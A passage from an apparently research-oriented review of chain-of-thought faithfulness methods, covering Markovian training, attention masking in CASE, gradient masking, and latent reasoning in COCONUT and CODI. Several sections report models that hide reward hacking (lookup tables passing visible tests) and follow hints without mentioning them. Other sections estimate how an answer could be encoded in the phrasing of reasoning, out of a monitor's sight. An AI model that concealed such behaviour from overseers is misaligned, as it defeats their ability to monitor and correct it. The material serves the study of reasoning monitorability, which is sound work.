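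*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) had already hidden the question from the step that produces the answer. It uses logic puzzles whose text supplies every necessary fact. A selection model reads the question and picks relevant sentences, such as "Emily is a wolf" and "wolves are afraid of mice". An inference model sees only those sentences and concludes that Emily is afraid of mice. The system adds this conclusion to the facts, repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds and gives the last conclusion as its answer.

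When the selection model could write freely, it often made up facts, so Creswell and colleagues had it score the sentences in the puzzle and take the most probable one. With this design, a model with 7 billion parameters performed more than twice as well across ten logic tasks as it did when answering directly. It also beat a model with 280 billion parameters that answered directly. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) describes a follow-up system in which the selection model may still only copy from the given text. This restriction limits what the selection model can pass on, but it also means the system can't handle questions that need outside knowledge or new wording.

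### Deleting the question

Markovian training removes the question from the answering stage without restricting the content of the reasoning. The name comes from Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the current one, here the text of the reasoning. Viteri and colleagues use one network for both stages. It reads the question and writes reasoning limited to between 50 and 150 tokens, depending on the task. The system then deletes the question, and the network predicts the answer from the reasoning text alone. The network computes new internal states from that text, so no cached states carry over from the question, an advantage over masking the question within a single run.

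Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the version Viteri and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026, averaged only 19.2% on five sets of questions before this training. They improved it by reinforcement learning, with the reward

reward = ln p(A | R) − ln p₀(A | R₀)

A is the correct answer and R is the reasoning that the model in training wrote. The second term comes from a frozen copy of the original model, which writes its own reasoning R₀ and predicts the answer from it. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 given the new reasoning and 0.2 given the frozen copy's reasoning, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39.

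Words are discrete choices, so ordinary gradient methods can't calculate how a small change to the network's parameters would alter the reward through the text. A policy gradient uses trial and error instead. The model writes a batch of different texts for the same question, and each text gets a reward. A text's score is its reward minus the batch's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the batch's rewards. The algorithm then makes texts with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. If a batch had two texts, and the correct answer had a probability of 0.8 given one and 0.2 given the other, their scores would be +1 and −1.

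The frozen copy's term is the same for every text in a batch, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the average. In the main version of the method, the term therefore records progress over the original model without affecting which texts the training favours.

The training loss has two more terms. Because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, one term directly trains it to assign the correct answer a higher probability given the reasoning. Without this term, mean accuracy after training was 62.0% instead of 66.6%. The other term penalises drift from the original model. It is 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of reasoning texts has moved from the original one. Viteri and colleagues intend this penalty to discourage private codes, to which the original model would assign low probability.

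### The cost in accuracy

For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a matching model that could still see the question when it answered.

| Question set | Before training | Question deleted | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic stories) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
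| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Mean | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

The gap averages 3.6 points but varies widely between tasks. MMLU alone accounts for nearly three-quarters of the average, while the differences on the sums, ARC-Challenge and SVAMP are within sampling error. MMLU's exam questions may contain details that the reasoner fails to carry over in 150 tokens, though no experiment tested this explanation. The gap on GSM8K may come more from the training algorithm than from the missing question. Two other versions of the training also deleted the question, and their models scored 61.6% and 62.2%, close to the 63.3% of the model that could see it.

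The original model scored 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which makes the improvement over it less impressive. Some of the gain probably came from learning to fit a usable answer into the available space.

### What happens when researchers corrupt the reasoning

Viteri and colleagues damaged the reasoning of both trained models by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting text from the front or back. Averaged over all kinds of damage, the model without the question lost 25.0 percentage points more accuracy than the other on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 more on SVAMP, 5.3 more on GSM8K and 4.4 more on MMLU.

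The same paper reports a similar test on Wikipedia articles, where the model reads 200 tokens, writes 50 tokens of notes and predicts the next 100 tokens. Corrupting a fifth of the notes lowered the log-probability of the real continuation by 0.235 more in the model that had only the notes. Corrupting all of the notes increased this difference to 0.981.

Part of this result follows from the design. If a researcher destroys all the reasoning, an answerer that can't see the question has nothing to work from, while one that can see it can start again. The test confirms that the deletion works as intended, but it doesn't show which part of the reasoning the answerer uses.

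The exception was adding fifteen numbers, where the model that could see the question lost 1.5 points more accuracy than the one that couldn't. Replacing a fifth of the characters in the reasoning eliminated about half of the correct answers in both models. Viteri and colleagues suggest that seeing the question may have hurt because it contradicted the garbled sums. The result also fits the earlier evidence on difficulty. A small model can't add fifteen numbers in one step, so it has to use its running totals whether or not it can see the question. Deleting the question increases dependence on the reasoning most when the model could have answered without it.

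Where the reasoning is cut may also matter. On ARC-Challenge, cutting text from the front lowered the score of the model without the question by 43.9 points more than that of its counterpart, while cutting from the back lowered it by only 6.9 points more. We would expect this if the model named its choice early and used the rest of its 50 tokens to justify it. On GSM8K, cutting from the back made the larger difference, which suggests that the result came at the end of a calculation. The two models wrote different texts, so these comparisons are only weak evidence of where the answers were.

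### An answer written into the reasoning

When the question is deleted, the answerer needs only the reasoning, which Viteri and colleagues therefore call sufficient. Jia and colleagues call this property completeness. It means that I(Q; A | R) is zero, so once the reasoning is known, the question gives no further information about the answer. They use "sufficiency" for a separate statistical property, which the training has to produce. A reasoner can satisfy both conditions by choosing an answer first and writing it in the reasoning.

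An answer needs very little space. Picking one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), so one token can carry up to log₂ 128,000 ≈ 16.97 bits. The 50 tokens that the model may write for ARC-Challenge can therefore carry

50 × 16.97 ≈ 848 bits

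or more than 400 times what the answer requires. Ordinary English uses only a tiny fraction of the possible token sequences, so the practical capacity is much lower, but the single letter "B" is enough. Even the sum of fifteen numbers between 1 and 99 takes fewer than 11 bits. Viteri and colleagues accept that limited length doesn't prevent this on question-answering tasks, where the answer is shorter than the reasoning.

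Researchers met the same problem in earlier two-part systems. In a rationale model, a selector picks words from a text, such as a film review, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes how the selector can pass on a comma for one class and a full stop for the other, so that the predictor learns to classify the text by its punctuation mark. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) concludes more generally that a sufficiently powerful selector can make the prediction itself and encode it in the words it selects.

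*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) proposes a remedy for rationale models: adding an opponent model that tries to predict the class from the words the selector left out. If the selector passes on only a comma, the opponent can predict the class from the informative words left behind, and training penalizes the selector. This remedy is hard to apply to a reasoner that writes new text, because there are no left-out words for the opponent to use.

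Concept bottleneck models, which first predict named properties of an input and then classify it from those properties alone, have a related fault called task leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines it as the model's representation of a concept carrying more information about the final label than the true concept does. The paper also notes that forcing the classifier to use only the bottleneck can make it much less accurate. The loss of accuracy on MMLU may reflect the same trade-off.

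Written reasoning can state the answer outright, so no hidden code is needed to pass it on. One published sample from Markovian training concerns a frog that weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest frog. In the reasoning, the model divides 120 by 10 to get 12, subtracts 12 from 120 and ends by stating that the difference is 108 pounds. The steps are correct, and the model may well have needed them to find 108, but the answerer can copy 108 from the last sentence without using anything before it. A better test than random damage would be to change the 12, leave the 108 and check whether the answer changes.

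Related experiments suggest that answerers often copy a result from the reasoning without following the argument. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) shuffled open models' reasoning on competition maths. Reordering the sentences didn't reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the reasoning. When they kept only the opening part, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. These models still had access to the question, so the results don't transfer directly to a system that deletes it. But if the models had been following the argument step by step, reordering the sentences should have lowered their accuracy.

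### Can the reasoner know the answer before it writes?

Viteri and colleagues reply that a model has a fixed number of layers, so it has little opportunity to work out a hard answer while it reads the question. The easiest way to get the right answer into the written reasoning is then to work it out there.

He and colleagues give this argument a precise form. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow computation can reach, where "shallow" means that the number of dependent steps doesn't grow with the input. A single pass through a transformer is shallow. An answer settled before writing therefore can't be right more often than the ceiling allows. They also prove that

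accuracy − ceiling ≤ η

where η is the average distance between the model's own reasoning texts and those of any shallow imitator, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If a model is 95% accurate on a task with a ceiling of 60%, every shallow imitator must differ from it by at least 0.35. The successful reasoning can't be decoration that a few passes could have produced.

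They tested this on a problem related to the swap problem, where a model must combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects. Small transformers that learned to write out each intermediate result solved it at every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the reasoning. On two sets of competition maths problems, erasing the reasoning lowered open models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. But the ceiling for those problems is unknown, and the theorems don't require the reasoning to be readable.

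The reply is much weaker for tasks that a model can solve in one pass. Cox and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal state just before it began to reason. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across five small models, the probes scored at least 0.98 when the model had to judge whether a statement contained an anachronism or whether a social interaction was acceptable. On logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most, they scored only 0.69 to 0.88.

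Pushing the internal state along the direction that a probe had found often reversed the answer, more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions, so the probe had found something that influenced the answer. These tests used ordinary models, but a Markovian reasoner also receives the whole question before it writes. Its answer could therefore be determined before the question is deleted, and the deletion can't prevent that.

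Which problems require written reasoning also depends on the model. Jia and Mu interpret their results on difficulty to mean that reasoning begins to matter as a model approaches the limit of what it can do. Viteri and colleagues trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, which find grade-school maths challenging. The argument from limited computation would not apply to such problems for GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all of a comparable set without written reasoning in the evaluation *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*.

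The penalty for drift offers some protection against codes, but encoding a short answer adds only a small penalty. Suppose the reasoner can phrase its text in four ways, all equally likely under the original model, and uses the phrasing to signal one of four options. Always choosing the right phrasing adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to the divergence, for a penalty of 0.1 × 1.39 ≈ 0.14. An answerer that would have guessed among the four options can then assign the correct one a probability of 1, which raises its log-probability by 1.39. The algorithm rescales rewards within each batch, so the relative weight of the penalty and the reward varies, but a penalty this small is unlikely to prevent a two-bit signal by itself. Stating the answer in plain words may add an even smaller penalty, since the original model often does that anyway.

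Viteri and colleagues argue that the reasoning isn't written in a code, because other models can use it. As Llama's training on GSM8K progressed, its reasoning also raised the probability that Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 gave to the correct answers. GPT-2 is an old and much smaller model that should be unable to read a sophisticated code, so this is good evidence that the text carries its information in ordinary language. But GPT-2 could also benefit from reasoning that simply states the answer, such as "108".

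Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, studied why reasoning from one model helps another. They showed weaker models a stronger model's reasoning in ten instalments and asked for an immediate answer after each. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, 94.5% of the weaker models' first correct answers came after the revealed text had stated the answer, so they succeeded mostly by finding the answer in the text.

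Results differed on other tasks. On a set of difficult exam questions, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the text stated the answer, probably because the weaker models already had some of the relevant knowledge. When Cheng and colleagues let the weaker models continue the reasoning on AIME, 88.1% of first correct answers came before the text stated the answer. Partial reasoning can therefore help another model work out the answer. But the GPT-2 test scored the correct answer directly after the complete reasoning, so it more closely resembles the version that required an immediate answer.

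Viteri and colleagues concede that a model could compute the answer while it reads the question and then write post hoc reasoning that happens to be correct. They consider this unlikely in practice because of the drift penalty and the limited length, but write, "we do not claim full faithfulness".

Reasoning written by a model that has already seen the answer is more likely to state that answer early. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares reasoning from models that had and hadn't seen the correct answer. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the text in 47.4% of cases when the model had seen it and 26.6% when it hadn't. Telling the informed models to derive the answer first reduced their rate only to 36.0%. However, an early answer isn't enough to identify a particular piece of reasoning as post hoc, because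 uninformed models also often state the answer early. A model can also settle on an answer without writing it down and then state it only in the last line.

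## Can one model be stopped from looking back at the question?

Markovian training hides the question by deleting it and running the network afresh on the reasoning. Attention masking needs only a single run. The model processes the question and writes its reasoning as usual, but a mask then prevents the answer tokens from attending to the question tokens.

An attention layer converts the score s(i, j) that token i gives to each earlier token j into a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

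weight of j = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

The mask sets the score to minus infinity whenever i is an answer token and j is a question token. Since exp(−∞) is zero, the question's stored values add nothing to the answer token, and all the weight goes to the unmasked positions. The mask has to cover every attention head (one of several attention units that work in parallel within a layer) in every layer, because any unmasked head would let answer tokens attend to the question.

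In the ticket problem, the model can no longer look up the payment of 50 in the question while it writes the answer, but it can still find that number in the sentence "subtract 42 from 50".

### What the reasoning's cached states still carry

The mask leaves open the indirect route through the cached states of the reasoning tokens, which the model computed with the question in view. Wang and colleagues, whose system CASE uses such a mask, prove that

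p(A | Q, H) = p(A | H)

where H stands for the cached states of the reasoning. This is weaker than their definition of faithful reasoning, which has the text R in place of H, and they acknowledge that masking doesn't remove what the states already encode about the question. In the ticket problem, the state stored at the word "Three" could contain the payment, or even the finished answer.

*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) uses this route on purpose. The method places a few special tokens after a prompt and stops all later tokens from attending to the prompt. Training then forces the model to compress the prompt into the states of the special tokens. These tokens are the same for every prompt, so a reader would learn nothing about the prompt from them.

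Some models pass information this way without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler such as dots between a question and its answer. In one example, the model had to add 93 to Mozart's age at death. With 100 dots in between, the large open model DeepSeek V3 attended less to the question and more to the dots, which had attended to the question. The researchers then took the cached states of the dots from one question and inserted them into a run on another question with the same number to add but a different fact. On average, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. A mask between question and answer would not block this route through the dots.

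Filler can also help without carrying information from the question. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that filler still improved one model's multiplication when the filler tokens had no access to any earlier text.

Ordinary reasoning tokens can hold useful hidden information too, although the evidence is harder to interpret. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied the state of one reasoning token at a time into a run where the model had to answer directly. For 99.5% of grade-school maths problems, including many where the original reasoning had gone wrong, at least one copy led Llama 3.1 8B to the correct answer. But they tried every reasoning token at about half of the layers, so each problem had many chances to produce a correct answer.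 The model could also still see the question in the direct-answer run, and some copies just prompted it to write out a new solution.

A designer can't close the indirect route by hiding the question earlier, because the reasoner needs the question. *Random Attention* (2026), a study of ways to shrink the key-value cache during long reasoning, found that discarding the question's states was catastrophic, unlike discarding reasoning states at random.

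Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, measured how much details in the prompt influence the answer directly and how much they influence it through the reasoning. They gave Qwen3-8B thyroid cases that it could almost never diagnose correctly without reasoning. The patient's sex contributed to at least 19% of its correct diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" to at least 24%, yet the reasoning almost never used either as a reason. The researchers then took reasoning that the model had written without one of these details, froze its text and cached states, and added the detail to the prompt. This produced only about 7% of the detail's total effect on the answer for sex, and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

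Most of the influence already ran through the reasoning, so a mask would have had little to block. But a reader couldn't see that influence, and the experiment doesn't show whether it lay in the cached states or in subtle changes to the wording.

### Training and masking in CASE

CASE combines the mask with training on four sets of examples. In the ticket problem, they would look like this:

| Training set | Question | Reasoning | Answer to learn |
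|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | Tickets cost 42 | 8 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Original | Tickets cost 40 | 10 |
| Biased question | Original, plus "An MIT professor believes the answer is 12" | Tickets cost 42 | 8 |
| Empty question | Removed | Tickets cost 42 | 8 |

A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the reasoning. If Q′ is the biased question and R′ and A′ are the counterfactual reasoning and its answer, the training loss is the average of

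−log p(R | Q) − log p(A | Q, R) − log p(A′ | Q, R′) − log p(A | Q′, R) − log p(A | R)

Only the first term trains the model to write reasoning. The other terms train it on which answer to give, so it doesn't learn to produce the false reasoning. The third term resembles FRODO's training on counterfactual reasoning, but here one model both writes the reasoning and gives the answer.

Wang and colleagues add the mask only after training. On multiple-choice questions, the mask hides the question but not the answer options, which the model needs to turn its conclusion into a letter. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on 500 school science questions from ARC-Easy. The last three columns give the share of answers that change when the researchers replace the reasoning with dots, replace it with counterfactual reasoning, or keep the reasoning but change the question.

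| System | Accuracy | Filler score | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.962 | 0.358 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 0.078 | 0.994 | 0.230 |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 0.610 | 0.968 | 0.018 |
| Training and mask | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.976 | 0.002 |
| Training, question deleted | 93.8% | 0.374 | 0.994 | 0.202 |

The original model already followed counterfactual reasoning 96.2% of the time, but it usually reached the same answer without reasoning. Training lowered the direct effect somewhat and hardly changed the filler score. The mask changed both greatly without reducing accuracy.

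CASE averaged 74.88% accuracy across three models and four question sets, almost the same as the 74.80% average of the strongest competing method in each setting. Its overall faithfulness score was on average 37% higher than the best competitor's.

### What the scores mean when the question is hidden

As with Markovian training, part of the improvement follows from the design, because a model that can't read the question directly has little information left to answer from when its reasoning is replaced with filler dots or cut short. These two tests provide two of the four measures whose geometric mean is the overall faithfulness score. On ARC-Easy, the mask alone raised the overall score from 0.165 to 0.627. The filler score rose almost fifteenfold and the cutting score ninefold, while the indirect effect barely changed.

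Wang and colleagues chose these two tests because they consider them among the most reliable, citing *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025). That study altered facts in models so that two versions gave the same answer for different reasons. It then checked whether each test gave a higher score to the explanation that matched the version being tested. All the tests, including these two, often did no better than chance.

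The filler scores also show that the masked model had information besides the reasoning. Blind guessing among four options would have changed about 75% of its answers, but only 63.6% changed. The answer options are one likely source. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models beat chance on ARC questions when given only the options. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) found that models don't seem to rely on this shortcut when they are also given the question, but the mask hides the question. The dots' cached states are another possible source, since the model computes them while it can still attend to the question.

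Deleting the question also removes these states, but the model then kept 62.6% of its original answers when given only dots for reasoning, compared with 36.4% under the mask. The masked model should have had at least as much information. Its higher filler score may therefore partly reflect disruption, because the model never trained with the mask and may perform badly with it when the reasoning is also missing.

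The direct effect of 0.202 after deletion is even stranger, because changing the question shouldn't affect an answerer that never receives it. One possible cause is random sampling, which Wang and colleagues used to generate the model's text. But two answers to the same question can differ only if at least one is wrong. This system was wrong 6.2% of the time, so sampling could account for a difference in at most 2 × 6.2% = 12.4% of cases.

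The answer options might explain the rest. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the altered questions, and its instructions didn't require it to keep the options the same. If it changed them, the answerer would have received new options even after the question was removed. But the masked system also received the options and used the same sampling settings, and its direct effect was only 0.002, or one answer in 500, so neither the options nor sampling explains why the two systems differ so much.

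Wang and colleagues conclude that masking works better than deletion because, they say, deletion also discards useful states formed with the question in view. Losing those states could explain lower accuracy, but not how a deleted question influences an answer. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these scores are poor evidence that masking makes the answer depend more on the reasoning than deletion does. The accuracy figures are more informative. Deletion lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on ARC-Easy and 1.2 on the harder ARC-Challenge, both within sampling error, so the text and the options were nearly always enough to reach the answer.

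The masked system's low direct effect may be a real result, depending on how the test handled the cached states of the old reasoning. Those states change when the model reads the same reasoning after a new question. If the test recomputed them, the new question could have affected the answer through them but almost never did. If the test reused the old states, the mask guaranteed a score near zero.

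On the true-or-false questions of StrategyQA, the measures point in opposite directions. Hiding the whole question can also hide the statement that the model has to judge, so Wang and colleagues varied the share of question tokens that they masked. These are the results for the trained Llama model:

| Question masked | Accuracy | Filler score | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
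| 0% | 71.8% | 0.326 | 0.992 | 0.226 |
| 20% | 72.0% | 0.566 | 0.944 | 0.192 |
| 40% | 73.8% | 0.738 | 0.940 | 0.244 |
| 60% | 75.4% | 0.862 | 0.884 | 0.364 |
| 80% | 76.6% | 0.930 | 0.834 | 0.480 |
| 100% | 71.4% | 0.950 | 0.746 | 0.650 |

Judging by the filler score, the answer seems to depend more on the reasoning as the mask hides more of the question. But the indirect effect falls and the direct effect nearly triples, which suggests that the answer depends less on the reasoning. Wang and colleagues chose to hide 80%, where accuracy was highest. At that setting, the mask without the training barely changed the filler score (0.706, against 0.708 for the original model) and raised the direct effect from 0.382 to 0.470.

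Sampling can't fully explain the direct effect of 0.650 under a complete mask. If the model answers "true" with probability p both times, its two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. Either information about the question passed through the reasoning's states, or many replies gave neither "true" nor "false" and were counted as changes. The filler scores of over 0.9 make the second explanation likely, since a blind guess should match the original answer about half the time.

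### Changing only what the model learns from

Jia and colleagues don't restrict the model's attention while it is in use. They change how it learns during reinforcement learning. The model still writes its responses with normal attention, and a program scores them as usual. The researchers alter only the training update that follows, in one of four ways:

- **Update mask:** Answer tokens can't read the prompt while the training program recomputes the probability of a finished response. The model therefore learns to produce the answer from the reasoning's states.
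- **Gradient mask:** The program computes the response's probability as usual, but the learning signal can't pass through the attention links from the answer to the prompt.
- **Reasoning-only gradients:** The network's parameters change only in response to the learning signal at reasoning tokens.
- **Adversarial perturbation:** The program shifts the prompt's internal states by ε × sign(∇L), a small step chosen to increase the training loss L. The model then trains on the shifted states, which makes the prompt a less dependable source.

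The model can read the question again as soon as training ends, so these methods can only change how it tends to answer, and can't guarantee anything about a particular answer.

The first test used arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time, such as "A Stanford professor guessed 12". Under standard training, a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. All four methods made the hint's value appear in the reasoning much more often. Most of the models still levelled off near 75% accuracy, about the same as copying the hint every time. Reasoning-only gradients did best on problems with wrong hints, so they also seem to have reduced copying.

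The mention rate can overstate disclosure because it counts any reasoning that contains the hinted number. If a model follows a hint of 12 and its reasoning ends with "the answer is 12", that reasoning counts as a mention even if it never refers to the hint.

Jia and colleagues therefore changed the hint's value in the prompt or in the reasoning and compared how far each change moved the model's answer probabilities. With D for the size of the movement, their index is

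(D from reasoning − D from prompt) / (D from reasoning + D from prompt)

The index became increasingly negative under standard training, which means the prompt had more influence than the reasoning. It stayed near or above zero for both masks and for reasoning-only gradients, while adversarial perturbation gave less consistent results. This is better evidence that the answer came to depend on the reasoning, although copying the number from the last line of the reasoning would also raise the index.

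In the second experiment, Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. They could cheat by writing a lookup table that stored the expected output for each visible test instead of repairing the program. With every method, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to pass nearly all the visible tests, but it passed only about 32% of the hidden ones, and its use of lookup tables increased.

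After standard training, the reasoning almost never revealed the cheating. In one example, the model listed generic edge cases in its reasoning, then submitted a lookup table. The update mask, adversarial perturbation and reasoning-only gradients all made models much more likely to write out the table in their reasoning first, and reasoning-only gradients did so most consistently. With the gradient mask, models of both sizes hid the cheating about as often as after standard training, possibly because the answer tokens could still attend to the prompt during the update, so other parts of the network could learn to use that information. A reviewer could also have found the lookup tables in the submitted code, so disclosing them in the reasoning made little practical difference here.

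The last test used Qwen2.5-7B on general mathematics problems. The researchers compared only standard training and reasoning-only gradients, because the computing resources the two masks need grow with the square of the text's length. They gave no hints during training and added wrong ones afterwards. The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints at similar rates. Among responses that followed a hint, the standard model mentioned it less and less as training went on. With reasoning-only gradients, the share that contained some trace of the hint levelled off at around 90%, and the share that openly acknowledged it held steady.

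## Do models that reason in hidden states use those states to answer?

The cached states behind written reasoning can hold information that no reader sees. Latent reasoning uses such hidden information deliberately. The model works through a problem in a series of vectors, called latent states, and writes out only the answer. This is faster than writing every step, but it leaves no reasoning text to compare with the answer, so researchers can only test whether the answer depends on the latent states by changing or removing them.

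### How COCONUT and CODI work

At the end of each step, a transformer's top layer produces a vector h, the last hidden state. An ordinary model uses h to choose a token, then feeds that token's embedding (the vector that represents it at the input) into the bottom layer. COCONUT, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, skips the token:

- Ordinary model: next input = embedding of the token chosen from h
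- COCONUT: next input = h

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method using GPT-2. A special token after the question switches the model into latent mode, and another switches it back to text after a fixed number of steps. Because the model doesn't choose words in latent mode, ordinary gradient methods can train the whole chain without the trial and error that Markovian training needs.

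There are no correct latent states for the model to copy, so Hao and colleagues train it in stages. For the ticket problem, the model would first learn to write "3 × 14 = 42" and "50 − 42 = 8". In the next stage, latent states replace "3 × 14 = 42", and the model learns to write the subtraction after them. Later, latent states replace the subtraction too. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so a latent state only has to help the model predict that text and doesn't have to represent 42.

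CODI trains all of its latent states at once. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, use one network as both teacher and student, a technique called self-distillation. As teacher, the network learns to write the reasoning R and the answer A. As student, it produces six latent states Z and then the answer. Leaving out averages over tokens, the loss for GPT-2 is

−log p(R, A | Q) − log p(A | Q, Z) + D

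where D is the distance between the teacher's and the student's internal states at the colon in "The answer is:", averaged over all layers. The teacher has read the written steps by that point, so matching its state gives the student a summary of their effect.

Shen and colleagues remove the last written step from the training examples, because the teacher might otherwise copy the result from it. In the ticket problem, this would leave only "3 × 14 = 42", so the state at the colon would have to reflect the subtraction. Keeping the last step lowered accuracy on grade-school maths from 43.7% to 31.7%. With the step removed, CODI nearly matched a GPT-2 model that wrote out its reasoning (44.1%) and did far better than one trained to answer directly (19.1%).

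CODI's second term, p(A | Q, Z), still includes the question Q, and COCONUT's answer tokens can also attend to the question. Either model can therefore answer without using its latent states, so higher accuracy doesn't show that it used them.

### Does COCONUT search through its latent states?

COCONUT's best results came on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about invented categories. A puzzle might state that Alex is a grimpus, every grimpus is a rorpus and every rorpus is a bompus, along with many irrelevant facts, then ask whether Alex is a bompus or a yimpus. Solving it means finding a path through a graph of categories.

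Hao and colleagues argued that COCONUT solves these puzzles by something like breadth-first search, which explores all the one-step options before any two-step ones. They made the model switch to text early and recorded the probability it gave to each possible next category. In one puzzle, "lempus" had the highest probability, 0.33, after one latent state. After two, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. They took this as evidence that a latent state can hold several possible paths at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one.

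Their own accuracy figures suggest that the latent states contributed little to this result. All of these systems use GPT-2:

| System | Graph puzzles | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Answer only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| COCONUT | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Same stages, pause tokens instead of latent states | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Same stages, nothing instead of latent states | 95.5% | 21.6% |
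| COCONUT without stages | 76.1% | 14.4% |

Like filler dots, pause tokens add computation without feeding the last hidden state back in. On the graph puzzles, gradually removing the written steps produced almost all of the improvement, even when nothing replaced them. Hao and colleagues suggest that the model's computational capacity may not be the main limit on these puzzles. On maths, feeding the hidden state back in added 10 points over pause tokens.

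In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the search-like pattern requires latent states. A model with pause tokens and COCONUT's training stages showed the same pattern, in which probability gradually concentrates on the correct branch. When they kept the latent states but mixed in examples from other stages 30% of the time during training, the probability on the correct branch fell with depth instead of rising. The pattern therefore depends on the training schedule and can appear in a model that never feeds its hidden state back.

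Similarly, finding an intermediate result in CODI's latent states doesn't show that the model used it to answer. Shen and colleagues converted each state into its five most likely words. Among correctly answered problems with one intermediate result, that result appeared in 97.1% of cases, falling to 75.0% for problems with three. But Aswal and colleagues found intermediate results more often in the pause-token model than in CODI, although the pause-token model was much less accurate.

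### Accuracy can rise while the answer stops following the facts

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether models on the graph puzzles follow the path that determines the answer. They changed one sentence in each puzzle to reverse the correct answer. In the example above, "every rorpus is a bompus" could become "every rorpus is a yimpus". They then used a breadth-first search program to confirm that the old answer was no longer reachable and the other option was. This worked for 405 of 500 puzzles. The rest had alternative paths, so no single edit could reverse the answer.

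Their main measure, counterfactual responsiveness, is the share of correctly answered puzzles on which the model switches to the new correct answer after the edit:

responsiveness = p(new answer after the edit | correct answer before it)

They applied it to GPT-2 models throughout training. Over the stages with two and three latent states, COCONUT's accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Someone who measured only accuracy would have concluded that the reasoning was improving.

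For the final comparison, Jin and colleagues used the version of each model that scored best on a separate validation set. Responsiveness was 0.725 for written reasoning, 0.166 for COCONUT, 0.038 for CODI and 0.003 for a model trained to answer directly. COCONUT answered 391 of the 405 original puzzles correctly but kept its old answer on 326 of those 391 after the edit.

The results of the model trained to answer directly help explain this. It got 80.2% of the original puzzles right but correctly changed its answer after only one of the edits. The puzzles evidently contain some cue to the answer that usually survives a one-sentence edit, and the latent models may have learned to use it. Confusion caused by unfamiliar edits is a less likely explanation, because near the end of training COCONUT scored 96.8% on edited puzzles whose answer stayed the same and 20.9% on matching puzzles whose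 answer changed. However, a model can get the puzzles with unchanged answers right by ignoring the edit.

Because these edits change the question, a model could follow every one by solving the new puzzle in its ordinary layers, without using its latent states. To measure dependence on the latent states more directly, Jin and colleagues also kept the question fixed and replaced all the latent states with random noise of the same size. This changed 13.9% of answers early in COCONUT's latent training. The trained model, however, barely used its latent states on this task. By the time of the final comparison, the noise changed none of the answers, and copying latent states between the original and edited versions of a puzzle changed only two of 2,430.

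### Training that preserves more of the response

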